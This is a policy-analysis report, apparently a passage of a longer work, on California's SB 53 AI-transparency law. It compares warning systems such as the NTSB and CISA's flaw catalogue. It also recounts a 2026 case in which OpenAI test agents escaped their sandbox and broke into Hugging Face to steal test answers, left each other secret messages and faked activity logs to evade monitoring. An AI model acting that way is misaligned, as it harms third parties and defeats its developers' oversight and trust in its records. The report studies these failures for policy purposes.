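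The mines also had one of the most powerful regulators in any of these cases. Federal inspectors visit every underground mine at least four times a year, and can fine the operator or order the miners out. Companies had to disclose these inspectors' citations and orders. The study is good evidence that publicity can strengthen existing regulation. It is much weaker evidence that publicity can replace regulation, which matters for AI because no inspector issues citations to developers and their investors have only the companies' own accounts.

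### Warnings to people who could respond

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, is the usual example of an agency that has influence without power. It can recommend changes to airlines, manufacturers and other agencies, but it can't order them to act. By its own count, recipients have acted acceptably on more than 80 percent of its recommendations.

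Several things help the board besides its reputation. It can subpoena evidence, so its account of an accident does not depend on the company's goodwill. The Department of Transportation must answer each recommendation addressed to it within 90 days, which makes ignoring one a public act. In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration can turn a recommendation into a binding rule. The 80 percent figure also includes changes that companies would have made anyway, and perhaps some recommendations that the board worded to be acceptable to the recipient.

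The National Transportation Safety Board's advice has had much less effect when following it was expensive. After two trains collided in Darien, Connecticut, in 1969, the board began to call for technology that stops a train automatically when the driver makes a mistake. The board was trusted and had excellent evidence, but Congress did not require such systems until 2008. Legislators were persuaded by a collision in Chatsworth, California, that killed 25 people. The railroads finished installing the systems in December 2020.

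Like the National Transportation Safety Board, Cal OES can't give orders. But it lacks the board's main advantages, which are the power to demand evidence and a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration to act on its advice.

In Somalia, no regulator could order anyone to act on the warnings. From the second half of 2010, two forecasting groups, one funded by the United States and the other run by the United Nations, warned that the rains were likely to fail and that hunger would follow. Large-scale funding arrived only after the UN declared a famine on July 20, 2011. Francesco Checchi and Courtland Robinson estimated in 2013 that about 258,000 more people died between October 2010 and April 2012 than would have died otherwise. About half of them were children under five.

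The forecasters were right and had given months of notice, but donors waited. The armed group al-Shabaab controlled much of the south and had barred many aid agencies, and American sanctions made donors afraid that their money would reach the group. Donor officials also risked criticism for spending heavily on a famine that might not come. They had the authority to spend the money, so legal power alone was not enough to bring early action.

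On January 30, 2020, the World Health Organization declared COVID-19 an international public health emergency, its highest level of alarm at the time. It then knew of 98 cases in 18 countries outside China. The recommendations that accompany such a declaration do not bind governments. In 2021 an independent panel led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, called February 2020 a lost month because so many countries had waited to see what would happen.

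Those countries had ample power over their own hospitals, laboratories and borders. South Korea had much the same information as other governments, but it had already worked out how to use it and acted early. Its health officials met test manufacturers on January 27, three days before the declaration, and approved a test about a week later under an emergency procedure created after a 2015 outbreak of another coronavirus.

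Somalia and the pandemic therefore count against a simple version of the critics' argument, that warnings fail because the people who receive them lack authority. They also give SB 53's defenders little support, since many officials who had both a warning and the authority to act still hesitated.

### Responses agreed in advance

Aid agencies have tried to remove this hesitation by agreeing on the response before the warning comes. They tested this in Bangladesh in July 2020, when a forecast of severe flooding on the Jamuna river crossed a threshold that the UN and its partners had set in advance. The UN released $5.2 million without waiting for the damage. The World Food Programme then sent about $53 by mobile phone to each of more than 23,000 households.

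Ashley Pople, Ruth Hill and colleagues found in *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (2021) that households given the money were 36 percent less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. Three months later they were still eating better than similar households that had received nothing, and reported greater wellbeing.

The payments were not assigned at random, so other differences between the households may explain part of the gap. The main comparison is also between early cash and no cash, so it shows that a payment triggered by a forecast can help, but not how much more it helps than the same payment made a few months later, when flood aid often arrives.

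Some of the reasons automatic responses suit floods do not apply to AI. Forecasters can use long river records to estimate how often a threshold will give a false alarm. A false alarm also wastes little, since $53 is useful to a poor family even if no flood comes. Ordering the withdrawal of an AI model by mistake would waste far more, and nobody has a comparable record of which test results come before a catastrophe. The Bangladesh method would transfer most easily to inexpensive measures, such as alerting hospitals or adding staff to a security team.

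The frameworks that SB 53 requires are a little like an agreed trigger, because a company commits to safeguards, on its own terms, before it sees a test result. The law does not require the state to make a similar commitment about what its agencies will do when a developer crosses a threshold.

### One warning, binding for some and advisory for others

Bangladesh and Somalia differ in too many ways to show what a commitment to act adds to a warning. A catalogue of software flaws that attackers are already exploiting allows a closer comparison. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security, launched the catalogue in November 2021 together with a directive. CISA's *BOD 22-01* orders civilian federal agencies to fix each listed flaw by a deadline. The default was two weeks for recent flaws and six months for older ones.

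An agency that can't make the fix in time must take the affected system off its network, and CISA grants no waivers. Companies, hospitals and local governments can read the same list the same day, but it doesn't require them to act.

CISA adds a flaw to its list only if the flaw has an official identification number, there is reliable evidence that attackers are exploiting it, and a clear remedy exists. The warning therefore comes after the first attacks, but it is still early for most organisations at risk. It must reach them quickly because, according to the directive, attackers were using 42 percent of exploited flaws on the day they became public, and half within two days.

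CISA's own *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000*, by Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley, reports that the share of listed flaws left open for 45 days or more fell by 72 percent at federal agencies, which were under orders to fix them. The share fell by 31 percent among state and local governments and critical infrastructure operators, which were under no such orders. The organisations in this second group had signed up for CISA's free scanning service, so they were probably more careful than average, and the true gap may be wider.

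*A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) provides a check from outside the government, though Edwards works for Bitsight, which sells security monitoring. In 2023, Bitsight scanned the internet-facing systems of 1.4 million organisations for flaws it could detect without breaking in, including 195 from the catalogue. Federal agencies fixed 63 percent more of the listed flaws by the deadline than other organisations did, a difference of about 15 percentage points.

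Federal agencies differ from a typical company in their budgets, staff and exposure to foreign spies, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the order. An earlier directive avoids this problem because it changed the rules for the same agencies. In 2015, CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 15-01* required them to fix critical flaws within 30 days of the weekly report that listed them, or justify the delay in detail. According to FedScoop's *Why patch management now takes agencies 20 days instead of 149*, Chris Krebs, then head of CISA, said the average time agencies took to patch after an alert fell from 149 days before the directive to 20 after it.

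| Measure | With a binding order | With only a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the share of listed flaws left open for 45 days or more (Goldstein and colleagues) | 72% (federal agencies) | 31% (states, local governments, infrastructure operators) |
| Critical flaws with a one-week deadline fixed in time (Edwards) | 53.6% (federal agencies) | 34.2% (all others) |
| Average time to fix a critical flaw after an alert (FedScoop) | 20 days (federal agencies, after the 2015 directive) | 149 days (federal agencies, before it) |

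The three measures have different weaknesses but support the same conclusion. The drop from 149 days to 20 is the strongest evidence, since the agencies had been getting alerts all along. Other improvements in federal security during those years could account for some of the drop.

Congress's auditors give a more mixed picture. GAO's *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020) found that agencies fixed 58 percent of critical flaws within 30 days in the directive's first year, 87 and 85 percent in the next two years, and 61 percent in the fourth. Officials blamed the drop on a 35-day government shutdown, which had sent home many of the people who do the repairs even though the order was still in force.

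Harder fixes took agencies even longer. A 2016 directive gave them 45 days to deal with urgent weaknesses in firewalls and other network equipment. After six months they had fixed only about half of the affected devices, and they reported finishing in October 2018, nearly two years late. GAO also found that, of the five directives it examined, CISA had independently checked compliance with only two and relied on the agencies' own reports for the other three. A government that can give orders still has to check whether they were followed, as it does with disclosures.

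The directive behind the catalogue required agencies to report their progress but did not punish them for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. The orders still worked surprisingly well, probably because each agency had to put somebody in charge of the work, aim for a set date and regularly update CISA. SB 53 is almost the reverse, with fines for failing to disclose but no deadline for reducing a danger once a company has disclosed it.

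Edwards estimates that organisations for which the warning was only advice took 174 days to fix half of their listed flaws and 621 days to fix half of their unlisted ones. This gap overstates the effect of listing, because the listed flaws were more serious to begin with. Nearly 60 percent of them were critical, against 30 percent of the others. When he compared flaws of equal severity, organisations fixed critical ones 2.6 times as fast if they were listed, but medium ones no faster. Even the difference for critical flaws overstates the catalogue's effect, since news that attackers are using a flaw also spreads in other ways.

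Organisations fixed listed flaws about 2.5 times as fast when criminals used them for ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. Large organisations were faster than small ones. Advisory warnings therefore worked best when readers expected to suffer the harm themselves and had the staff to prevent it. Still, by Edwards's count, organisations met the deadline for only 40 percent of the listed flaws he detected.

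More recent figures are worse. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports on Verizon's annual study of data breaches, which covered more than 13,000 organisations. These organisations fully fixed 26 percent of their listed flaws in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before, and the median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. The median number of listed flaws each organisation faced meanwhile grew from 11 to 16. Abbasi (2026), whose company Qualys supplied more than a billion repair records for the study, says in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that defenders are working harder than ever and still falling behind. The totals do not separate federal agencies from other organisations, so they do not show whether the advantage of a binding order has grown or shrunk since 2023.

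All of these studies count repairs rather than the attacks those repairs prevented. The closest available measure of danger comes from a CISA official, who testified that federal systems' exposure through listed, internet-facing flaws fell by 79 percent between the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years, even though the list had grown, The Record reported.

In June 2026 CISA issued a directive that updates its older ones and tightens the rules for the agencies it can command. CISA (2026) warned that AI may leave defenders even less time between the release of a fix and the first attacks. Agencies now have three days to fix the most dangerous flaws and 14 or 60 days for less urgent ones. Other organisations may use the directive as guidance, but some private companies have to follow it in practice. FedRAMP (2026), the federal program that approves cloud services for government use, is making its suppliers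 adopt matching rules by December 7, 2026.

For SB 53, the comparison suggests that an advisory warning has some value and that an order can add a lot to it. But the warnings in CISA's catalogue are easier to act on, because CISA lists a flaw only when there is something people can do about it. A developer may have to report a dangerous capability to California when nobody knows of a fix.

CISA's orders also apply only to the people who run vulnerable systems, and the directive doesn't let CISA make a software company withdraw a faulty product. The federal results are therefore evidence for a power to order defensive preparation, but they don't show what a power to halt models would achieve. A state could set similar deadlines for its own departments without any authority over AI developers.

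## What did SB 53 reveal in its first year?

SB 53 had been in force for just over six months when AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into another company's computers. Agents are AI systems that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision. The law did not require OpenAI to tell the state about the break-in.

### The July incident

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released, and a more capable prototype that it says it never meant to release. OpenAI confined the models to an isolated environment, but they got onto the internet. According to OpenAI (2026), they inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

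The agents carried out about 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13, according to a Politico report quoted in the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for legislators. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that the attack on Hugging Face itself lasted about two and a half days. Mission Local reported that around 700 agents took part.

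Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. It told the public on July 16 that an AI agent had attacked it. On July 21, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible.

Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. Its announcement says its own security team discovered the unusual activity. But according to the attorney general's complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Both could be true if the team noticed the activity but did not realise that agents had left the test environment.

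Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, before the attack. Reuters later linked the company to an incident that month in which agents hijacked a German website. The complaint alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. The state still has to prove this. If the allegation is true, those weeks were the best chance for an early warning, because by July 16 a report could only describe an attack that was already over.

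### Why OpenAI did not have to report it

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The table compares the published facts with the four clauses of the definition, as they appear in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| What the law makes reportable | What happened in July | Reportable? |
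|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury | The agents wanted test answers, and there were no reported injuries | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | The models escaped control and carried out an unsupervised cyberattack, but no account describes more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | No |
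| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, with no reported injuries | No |
| Deception of the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit it, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs | Arguable |

The evidence of deception comes from METR, a nonprofit AI evaluator that later investigated the incident. Faking activity logs looks very much like deceiving the developer to get around its monitoring, so whether OpenAI had to report depends on the other two conditions in that clause.

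KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. That reading seems too broad. The law excludes tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, but OpenAI designed this one to elicit hacking. KQED also notes that nobody had told the models to leave the test environment or attack another company.

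OpenAI has a stronger argument on catastrophic risk. It describes the models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal, which is some way from causing mass casualties. But hundreds of agents escaped their developer's control and jointly attacked a company, and the statute names evading control as one route to catastrophe. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the incident meets the statute's definition of catastrophic risk, and OpenAI is the first to decide.

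Legislators may not have had the deception clause in mind. The Assembly's background paper for the August hearing describes reportable incidents as those resulting in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. It omits deception, the only one of the four incident types that can trigger a report before anyone is hurt.

Outsiders also can't easily check whether the law covers a particular model, because developers don't have to publish how much computing power they used. There may be no public information about a prototype that never leaves the company.

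Cal OES defended the threshold to Mission Local, saying the law was never meant to cover every security breach at an AI company. That is a fair reason to exclude ordinary break-ins, in which the AI company is the victim, but a weak one for excluding an attack by a developer's own models on somebody else. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He was running for Congress when he said so, and had an interest in showing that the veto was a mistake.

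A broader definition alone might not have produced an earlier warning. If OpenAI had been required to report the attack and had discovered it on July 16, the day of Hugging Face's announcement, the 15-day deadline would have fallen on July 31, ten days after OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly. The 72-hour deadline in the New York and Illinois laws would have fallen on July 19, two days before OpenAI's announcement but still about a week after the attack ended. To prevent the attack, somebody would have had to report the signs of trouble in May or June.

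### How officials found out anyway

The victim gave the first public warning. California requires companies to disclose certain data breaches, but KQED notes that no similar public disclosure rule applies to a developer whose models carry out a hack. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. Some officials may therefore have learned of the incident before the public did, through contact that SB 53 did not require.

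OpenAI's announcement then led Anthropic to find incidents it had missed in its own tests. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the August hearing, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), that the company had reviewed 141,000 of its test logs because of what happened at OpenAI. It found three cases in which a test environment was connected to the internet by mistake and Anthropic's models got into real organisations' systems. Anthropic stopped the testing, notified the organisations and brought in an outside group to review the incidents. It published its findings on July 30, nine days after OpenAI's announcement.

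This is the best evidence from the year that information can change what a developer does without an order. But little of the credit belongs to SB 53, because both companies disclosed voluntarily. The episode also points to a gap in the law, which requires a developer's framework to describe how it identifies critical safety incidents but sets no minimum for how hard it has to look. The reporting deadline runs from the day a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that never reviews its logs will have less to report than one that does.

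For the same reason, a company's silence does not prove it has had no incidents. In July, KQED warned against reading too much into the lack of disclosures from Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and Chinese developers. By early September, Meta had disclosed incidents.

Much of what the public knows about the agents' behaviour comes from a late-August report by METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group. OpenAI voluntarily gave the two groups access but limited their work. They could study only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of its security failures, or how well it investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, praised the report but said it left open "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it". Officials would want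 to know this when deciding whether to trust the company.

The California attorney general's office opened an investigation in September and then served OpenAI with a subpoena, Duball reported on October 2 in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. According to the complaint in the state's later lawsuit, OpenAI admitted to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also says the company answered the subpoenas mostly with public material and heavily summarised, redacted messages.

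We can infer little about severity from the figure of 80, since a loss of control could be anything from a brief, harmless connection to a serious attack. But the figure is far higher than the number of incidents OpenAI had publicly described by the end of July, and the attorney general got it by investigating.

### What Cal OES has received

Cal OES has published no figures on how many reports it has received, how many people review them or what it has done in response. Its reporting instructions, in *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, describe a confidential portal. The portal belongs to the centre that coordinates the state's response to cyberattacks, so reports at least arrive near people who could use them for defence. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and co-authors lists a contributor who has since moved to Cal OES, so the office has hired at least one person who knows the subject.

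The first annual summary is due from January 1, 2027. The statute requires it to include anonymised totals, but not to describe the office's staff or how the office responded to any report. If every developer reads the definition as Cal OES did in August, the summary could accurately report no incidents for a year in which one company admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times.

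At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." Cal OES may share incident reports with the Legislature but does not have to. An absence of reports could mean that nothing reportable happened or that companies are breaking the law, and Bauer-Kahan has no way to know which.

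Besides incident reports, Cal OES could have heard about the danger through OpenAI's internal-use summaries. OpenAI never released the prototype, so it didn't need to publish a transparency report for it. On the default three-month schedule, though, it would have owed Cal OES about two rounds of summaries before the attack. The summaries are confidential, so the public doesn't know whether OpenAI sent any, or whether they mentioned agents escaping from tests.

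If a summary did contain such a warning, Cal OES would have had even fewer options for responding than it has with an incident report. The act expressly allows the office to forward incident reports and employee reports, but not internal-use summaries. The summaries are therefore the hardest of these documents to pass to someone who could act on them, even though they are the most likely to give early warning.

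### OpenAI's missing risk ratings

The public part of SB 53 did produce a warning, though a watchdog group had to assemble it. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet the law's requirements. In it, OpenAI promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Each tier has its own safeguards.

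In September, a nonprofit called the Midas Project compared this promise with what OpenAI had released since. It found that three releases had no tiers in any category: the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The Midas Project alleges that this broke SB 53.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It said that its older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, and that the newer document explains how the company's practices fit particular legal requirements. OpenAI did rate the models under the older framework and put Astra at the highest level for cyber risk. But according to the Midas Project, that framework includes no assessment of loss of control.

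This reply doesn't answer the main allegation, because once a company publishes a framework under SB 53, it has to follow that framework even if it prefers other documents. A large developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, and their results, by the time it releases a model, which weakens any defense that OpenAI assigned the tiers privately. The argument from this publication requirement is strongest for loss of control, because the statute lists a model evading its developer's control among the ways a catastrophe could happen, and weaker for harmful manipulation, which the statute does not list.

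OpenAI also can't use good faith as a defence, since that defence covers misleading statements and not a failure to follow the framework. But it could lawfully drop the tiers from now on by publishing a revised framework and a justification.

GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that attacked Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June without a loss-of-control tier. A rating might not have predicted the attack, because OpenAI could have judged the risk to be low. But OpenAI would still have had to state its view publicly, and others could have compared that view with what the agents had already been doing.

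The possible fines are small, though the act doesn't specify how to count violations. The maximum is $3 million if each release counts as one violation, or $12 million if each missing rating does.

It is also unclear whether anyone in government is pursuing the matter. When the Midas Project made an earlier allegation, about a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex, the attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny an investigation. The state later sued OpenAI over its loss of control of agents, but the complaint's title page cites unfair-competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53.

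### Did developers behave differently?

Many of the documents that SB 53 requires existed before the law. The Legislature acknowledged in the act that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, though with uneven content. The law made these frameworks compulsory and enforceable. It also led OpenAI to add a second framework alongside its old one, and the company's description of the new document suggests that its purpose was mainly legal. If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI did not change how it assessed its models.

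The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, grades AI developers in its AI Safety Index. The latest edition, cited by KQED, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain dangerous capabilities. SB 53 may have contributed, because a company has less reason to make a bold promise if the state can fine it for breaking one. Competition between the companies is at least as likely an explanation, and nothing published so far shows how much each contributed.

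The clearest changes in practice followed the July attack. OpenAI deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. It also tightened controls on its infrastructure, which somewhat slowed its research. In August the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The law's duty to summarise internal risks may also have led companies to run assessments they would otherwise have skipped, but there is no public evidence that it did.

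### Missing warnings and missing powers

The state had no warning in July. Hugging Face had stopped the attack before the public heard of it, and SB 53 had not required OpenAI to report the earlier signs. An official with the power to shut down OpenAI's tests would have had no obvious reason to use it in time. Better warning would have required a definition of reportable incidents that covers escapes before anyone is hurt, a shorter reporting deadline and some duty to look for incidents. In November, California's governor proposed wider reporting and an emergency shutdown power (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Only the wider reporting addresses the lack of warning.

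OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra, released in September, at its highest level of cyber risk. Anyone who compared the model's system card with OpenAI's framework could also see that the loss-of-control rating was missing, but SB 53 did not let any official delay the release until OpenAI supplied it. More reporting would not have helped, because the relevant facts were already public.

In most of the failures that came to light in 2026, the warning was missing. Cases where officials had a warning but could not act on it may be more common than this record suggests, because any alarming summary that reached Cal OES would still be confidential.

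## Did the warnings lead to stronger laws?

SB 53's defenders say the evidence it produces will help legislators write better laws later. California's politicians did begin work on stronger laws in 2026, but most of the evidence that moved them came from sources other than SB 53. When the Legislature returned on December 7, it had not amended SB 53 or given officials power over any AI model.

| Date | Step | Days since previous step | Days since OpenAI's announcement |
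|---|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | – | – |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models attacked Hugging Face | 201 | 0 |
| August 21 | OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 | 31 | 31 |
| About September 9 | Governor Newsom signs SB 813 and AB 1405, on outside checks of AI models | 19 | 50 |
| September 18 | Newsom orders a study of possible amendments | 9 | 59 |
| November 18 | The state publishes its recommendations | 61 | 120 |
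| By November 19 | Governor-elect Xavier Becerra pledges to legislate | 1 | 121 |
| December 7 | The Legislature returns and members introduce bills | 18 | 139 |

Much of the delay was due to the legislative calendar. The 2026 session ended on August 31, and the Legislature could not pass a bill for the next 98 days unless the governor called a special session.

### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI was the first major AI developer to call for changes to SB 53, according to Constantin. It wanted the law to cover frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor those models for serious incidents. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity rules throughout development, to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

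The monitoring duty would fill a gap, because SB 53 sets no minimum for how hard a developer must look for incidents. But OpenAI defined those incidents narrowly, as conduct that could both get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The attack on Hugging Face would probably qualify, since the agents broke in to find test answers. An agent that took over somebody's server only to use its computing power might not, although that could be the earliest sign that a developer is losing control.

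OpenAI said it wanted to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry". In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) also gives a less generous explanation. Stricter rules could protect OpenAI's lead because competitors may find it harder to absorb the cost, and asking for them could improve the company's standing with regulators and investors after the attack. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had taken "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

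SB 53's revenue threshold weakens this suspicion, because if the amendments kept it, they would burden OpenAI's large rivals and spare most start-ups. OpenAI would still gain something, since it had already begun paying for tighter controls and a new rule would make the other large developers pay too. The request also came ten days before the session ended, leaving legislators almost no time to act on it in 2026.

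The proposal may still be a good one despite this. It also weakened an argument the industry might otherwise have used against wider reporting, because it is harder to call a duty unworkable once one of the largest developers has asked for it.

### Two laws that were already on their way

SB 813 sets up a system of independent verification organisations with the expertise to assess AI models for safety risks. California's Government Operations Agency will set requirements for their competence, methods and independence. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their conduct and financial independence. Newsom signed SB 813 on a Wednesday, according to the Manteca Bulletin's *Newsom signs McNerney's bill to assess potential AI safety risks*. The date was most likely September 9. He had signed the auditing bills by September 15, when *California Leads the Way With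 New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reviewed the session.

Both laws began as bills that predate the July attack, although their dates make them look like a response to it. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the Democrat who wrote SB 813, announced the bill in March 2025. This was a week after Newsom's expert working group released a draft report recommending third-party assessments, and six months before Newsom signed SB 53. In June 2026, also before the attack, McNerney and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, were amending their bills to fit together, according to *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*, from McNerney's office.

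The attack may have eased SB 813's last steps into law. The bill passed the Senate by 37 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 53 to 4 (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). When Newsom signed it, McNerney pointed to news from that week about the danger of powerful AI systems working with agents. He also credited the governor's working group, whose recommendation the law carries out (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

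The attack did not make SB 813 any stricter. The June version of the bill would have created a new state commission to write voluntary safety standards. The final law gives that work to an existing agency and is still voluntary, so developers don't have to give verifiers access.

### The executive order and the November report

Newsom went further on September 18. In Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), he gave the Government Operations Agency until May 1, 2027 to publish the criteria for verifiers under SB 813, and until December 1, 2027 to complete its first tasks under AB 1405. He also asked the agency to advise him by November 16 on four possible changes to the law:

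- placing verifiers inside the largest developers' offices to carry out periodic audits;
- having verifiers check the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that SB 53 requires;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include a range of losses of control, such as those that developers had recently reported.

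Newsom's order revived parts of SB 1047, a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

The agency published its answer, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 18, after consulting Cal OES and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the professors Alondra Nelson, Rob Reich and Gillian Hadfield. Reich said that a frontier developer's staff cafeteria gets more oversight than its models do.

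Its most basic recommendation, according to the Governor of California, is that the state should set baseline safety standards for all AI companies. Such standards would limit each developer's freedom to choose its own danger thresholds and give outside auditors something to measure a company against besides its own promises.

Developers would then have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters article carried by Lost Coast Outpost, reports that the state would license the verifiers and could revoke the licence of one that lacked independence or skill. The state would also consider assigning verifiers to companies, so that developers could not pick their own. Rif Saurous, who works for the evaluator METR, had told a Senate hearing in October that auditors are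 "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies that decide whether to work with them again.

The agency recommends widening the definition of a reportable incident and cutting the usual reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. If OpenAI learned of the July attack from Hugging Face, even a report filed within 48 hours would have come after the attack had ended, so the wider definition matters more. If it had covered harmless escapes, OpenAI might have had to report the signs of trouble in May and June, provided it had recognised them.

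The report also proposes fixes for two smaller weaknesses in SB 53, extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees and requiring developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. A surcharge on the fees companies pay their auditors would fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service. The remaining proposals, which include an emergency shutdown power and limits on using AI to build AI, would give the state authority over the models themselves.

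Anthropic said it was encouraged that the report had advanced the discussion of independent evaluation, but this was well short of endorsing every proposal.

### From recommendations to bills

Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will probably decide what happens to the recommendations. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), Becerra called them a starting point and said trust in AI "is earned through verification, not pinky promises". He promised to move quickly with the Legislature on standards, verification, full incident reporting and shutdown authority.

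AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside audits of frontier AI, urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers rather than wait. Newsom said in late November that he would love to call a session, "but I need a partner," meaning the leaders of the Legislature, who had not publicly agreed (Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026)). On December 1 he announced a more modest plan to issue another executive order the following week, so that agencies could start preparing for laws the Legislature had yet to pass (Wolffe's *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (2026)).

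On December 7, Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act with the support of Attorney General Rob Bonta. Frontier developers would have to publish monthly reports on how they use their computing power, and Cal OES could step in if AI development sped up dangerously. A separate bill from McNerney would require continuous oversight by the verifiers that SB 813 created. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) describes both bills and McNerney's proposal for a temporary pause on self-improving AI. The package also covers safety standards and emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

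Becker's bill would let Cal OES act on some of the warnings it receives, instead of only passing them along.

It is too early to say which proposals will survive. Wider incident reporting looks most likely to pass, since OpenAI has asked for a version of it and it would burden developers much less than a forced delay. The binding powers are less likely to pass, and the lopsided votes for SB 813 are weak evidence of their chances because legislators were voting for a voluntary scheme.

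### What prompted the new proposals

In the executive order, Newsom cited "revelations" that AI agents had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months, and that people had apparently tried to use AI products to create bioweapons. He wrote that these revelations had led many Americans and some company leaders to call for slower development and stricter regulation. He did not list any report filed under SB 53 among his reasons for acting.

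SB 53's incident reports probably did little to prompt the order, because Cal OES had already told legislators that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold for a report. Confidential reports could still have influenced officials without anyone mentioning them, and the Government Operations Agency did consult Cal OES.

Hugging Face, the victim, has a better claim to have started the process. Its disclosure on July 16 made it risky for OpenAI to stay silent. Five days later, OpenAI revealed the most politically important fact, that the attacker was a leading developer's own model.

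But Newsom issued the order only 59 days after that announcement, and some of what he emphasised had come out in between. At a security conference in August, OpenAI staff described how the agents had worked together. Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own, METR and Redwood Research published their investigation, and reporters traced the trouble back to May. Together, these disclosures probably influenced Newsom more than the first announcement did, and SB 53 required almost none of them.

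Another explanation is political. Newsom is widely expected to run for president, and he released the November report in Washington while attacking President Trump's record on AI. Voters were receptive too. McNerney's office cited polling in which two-thirds of Americans had little or no confidence in the federal government to regulate AI effectively. Given these incentives, Newsom might have proposed tougher rules after a smaller incident.

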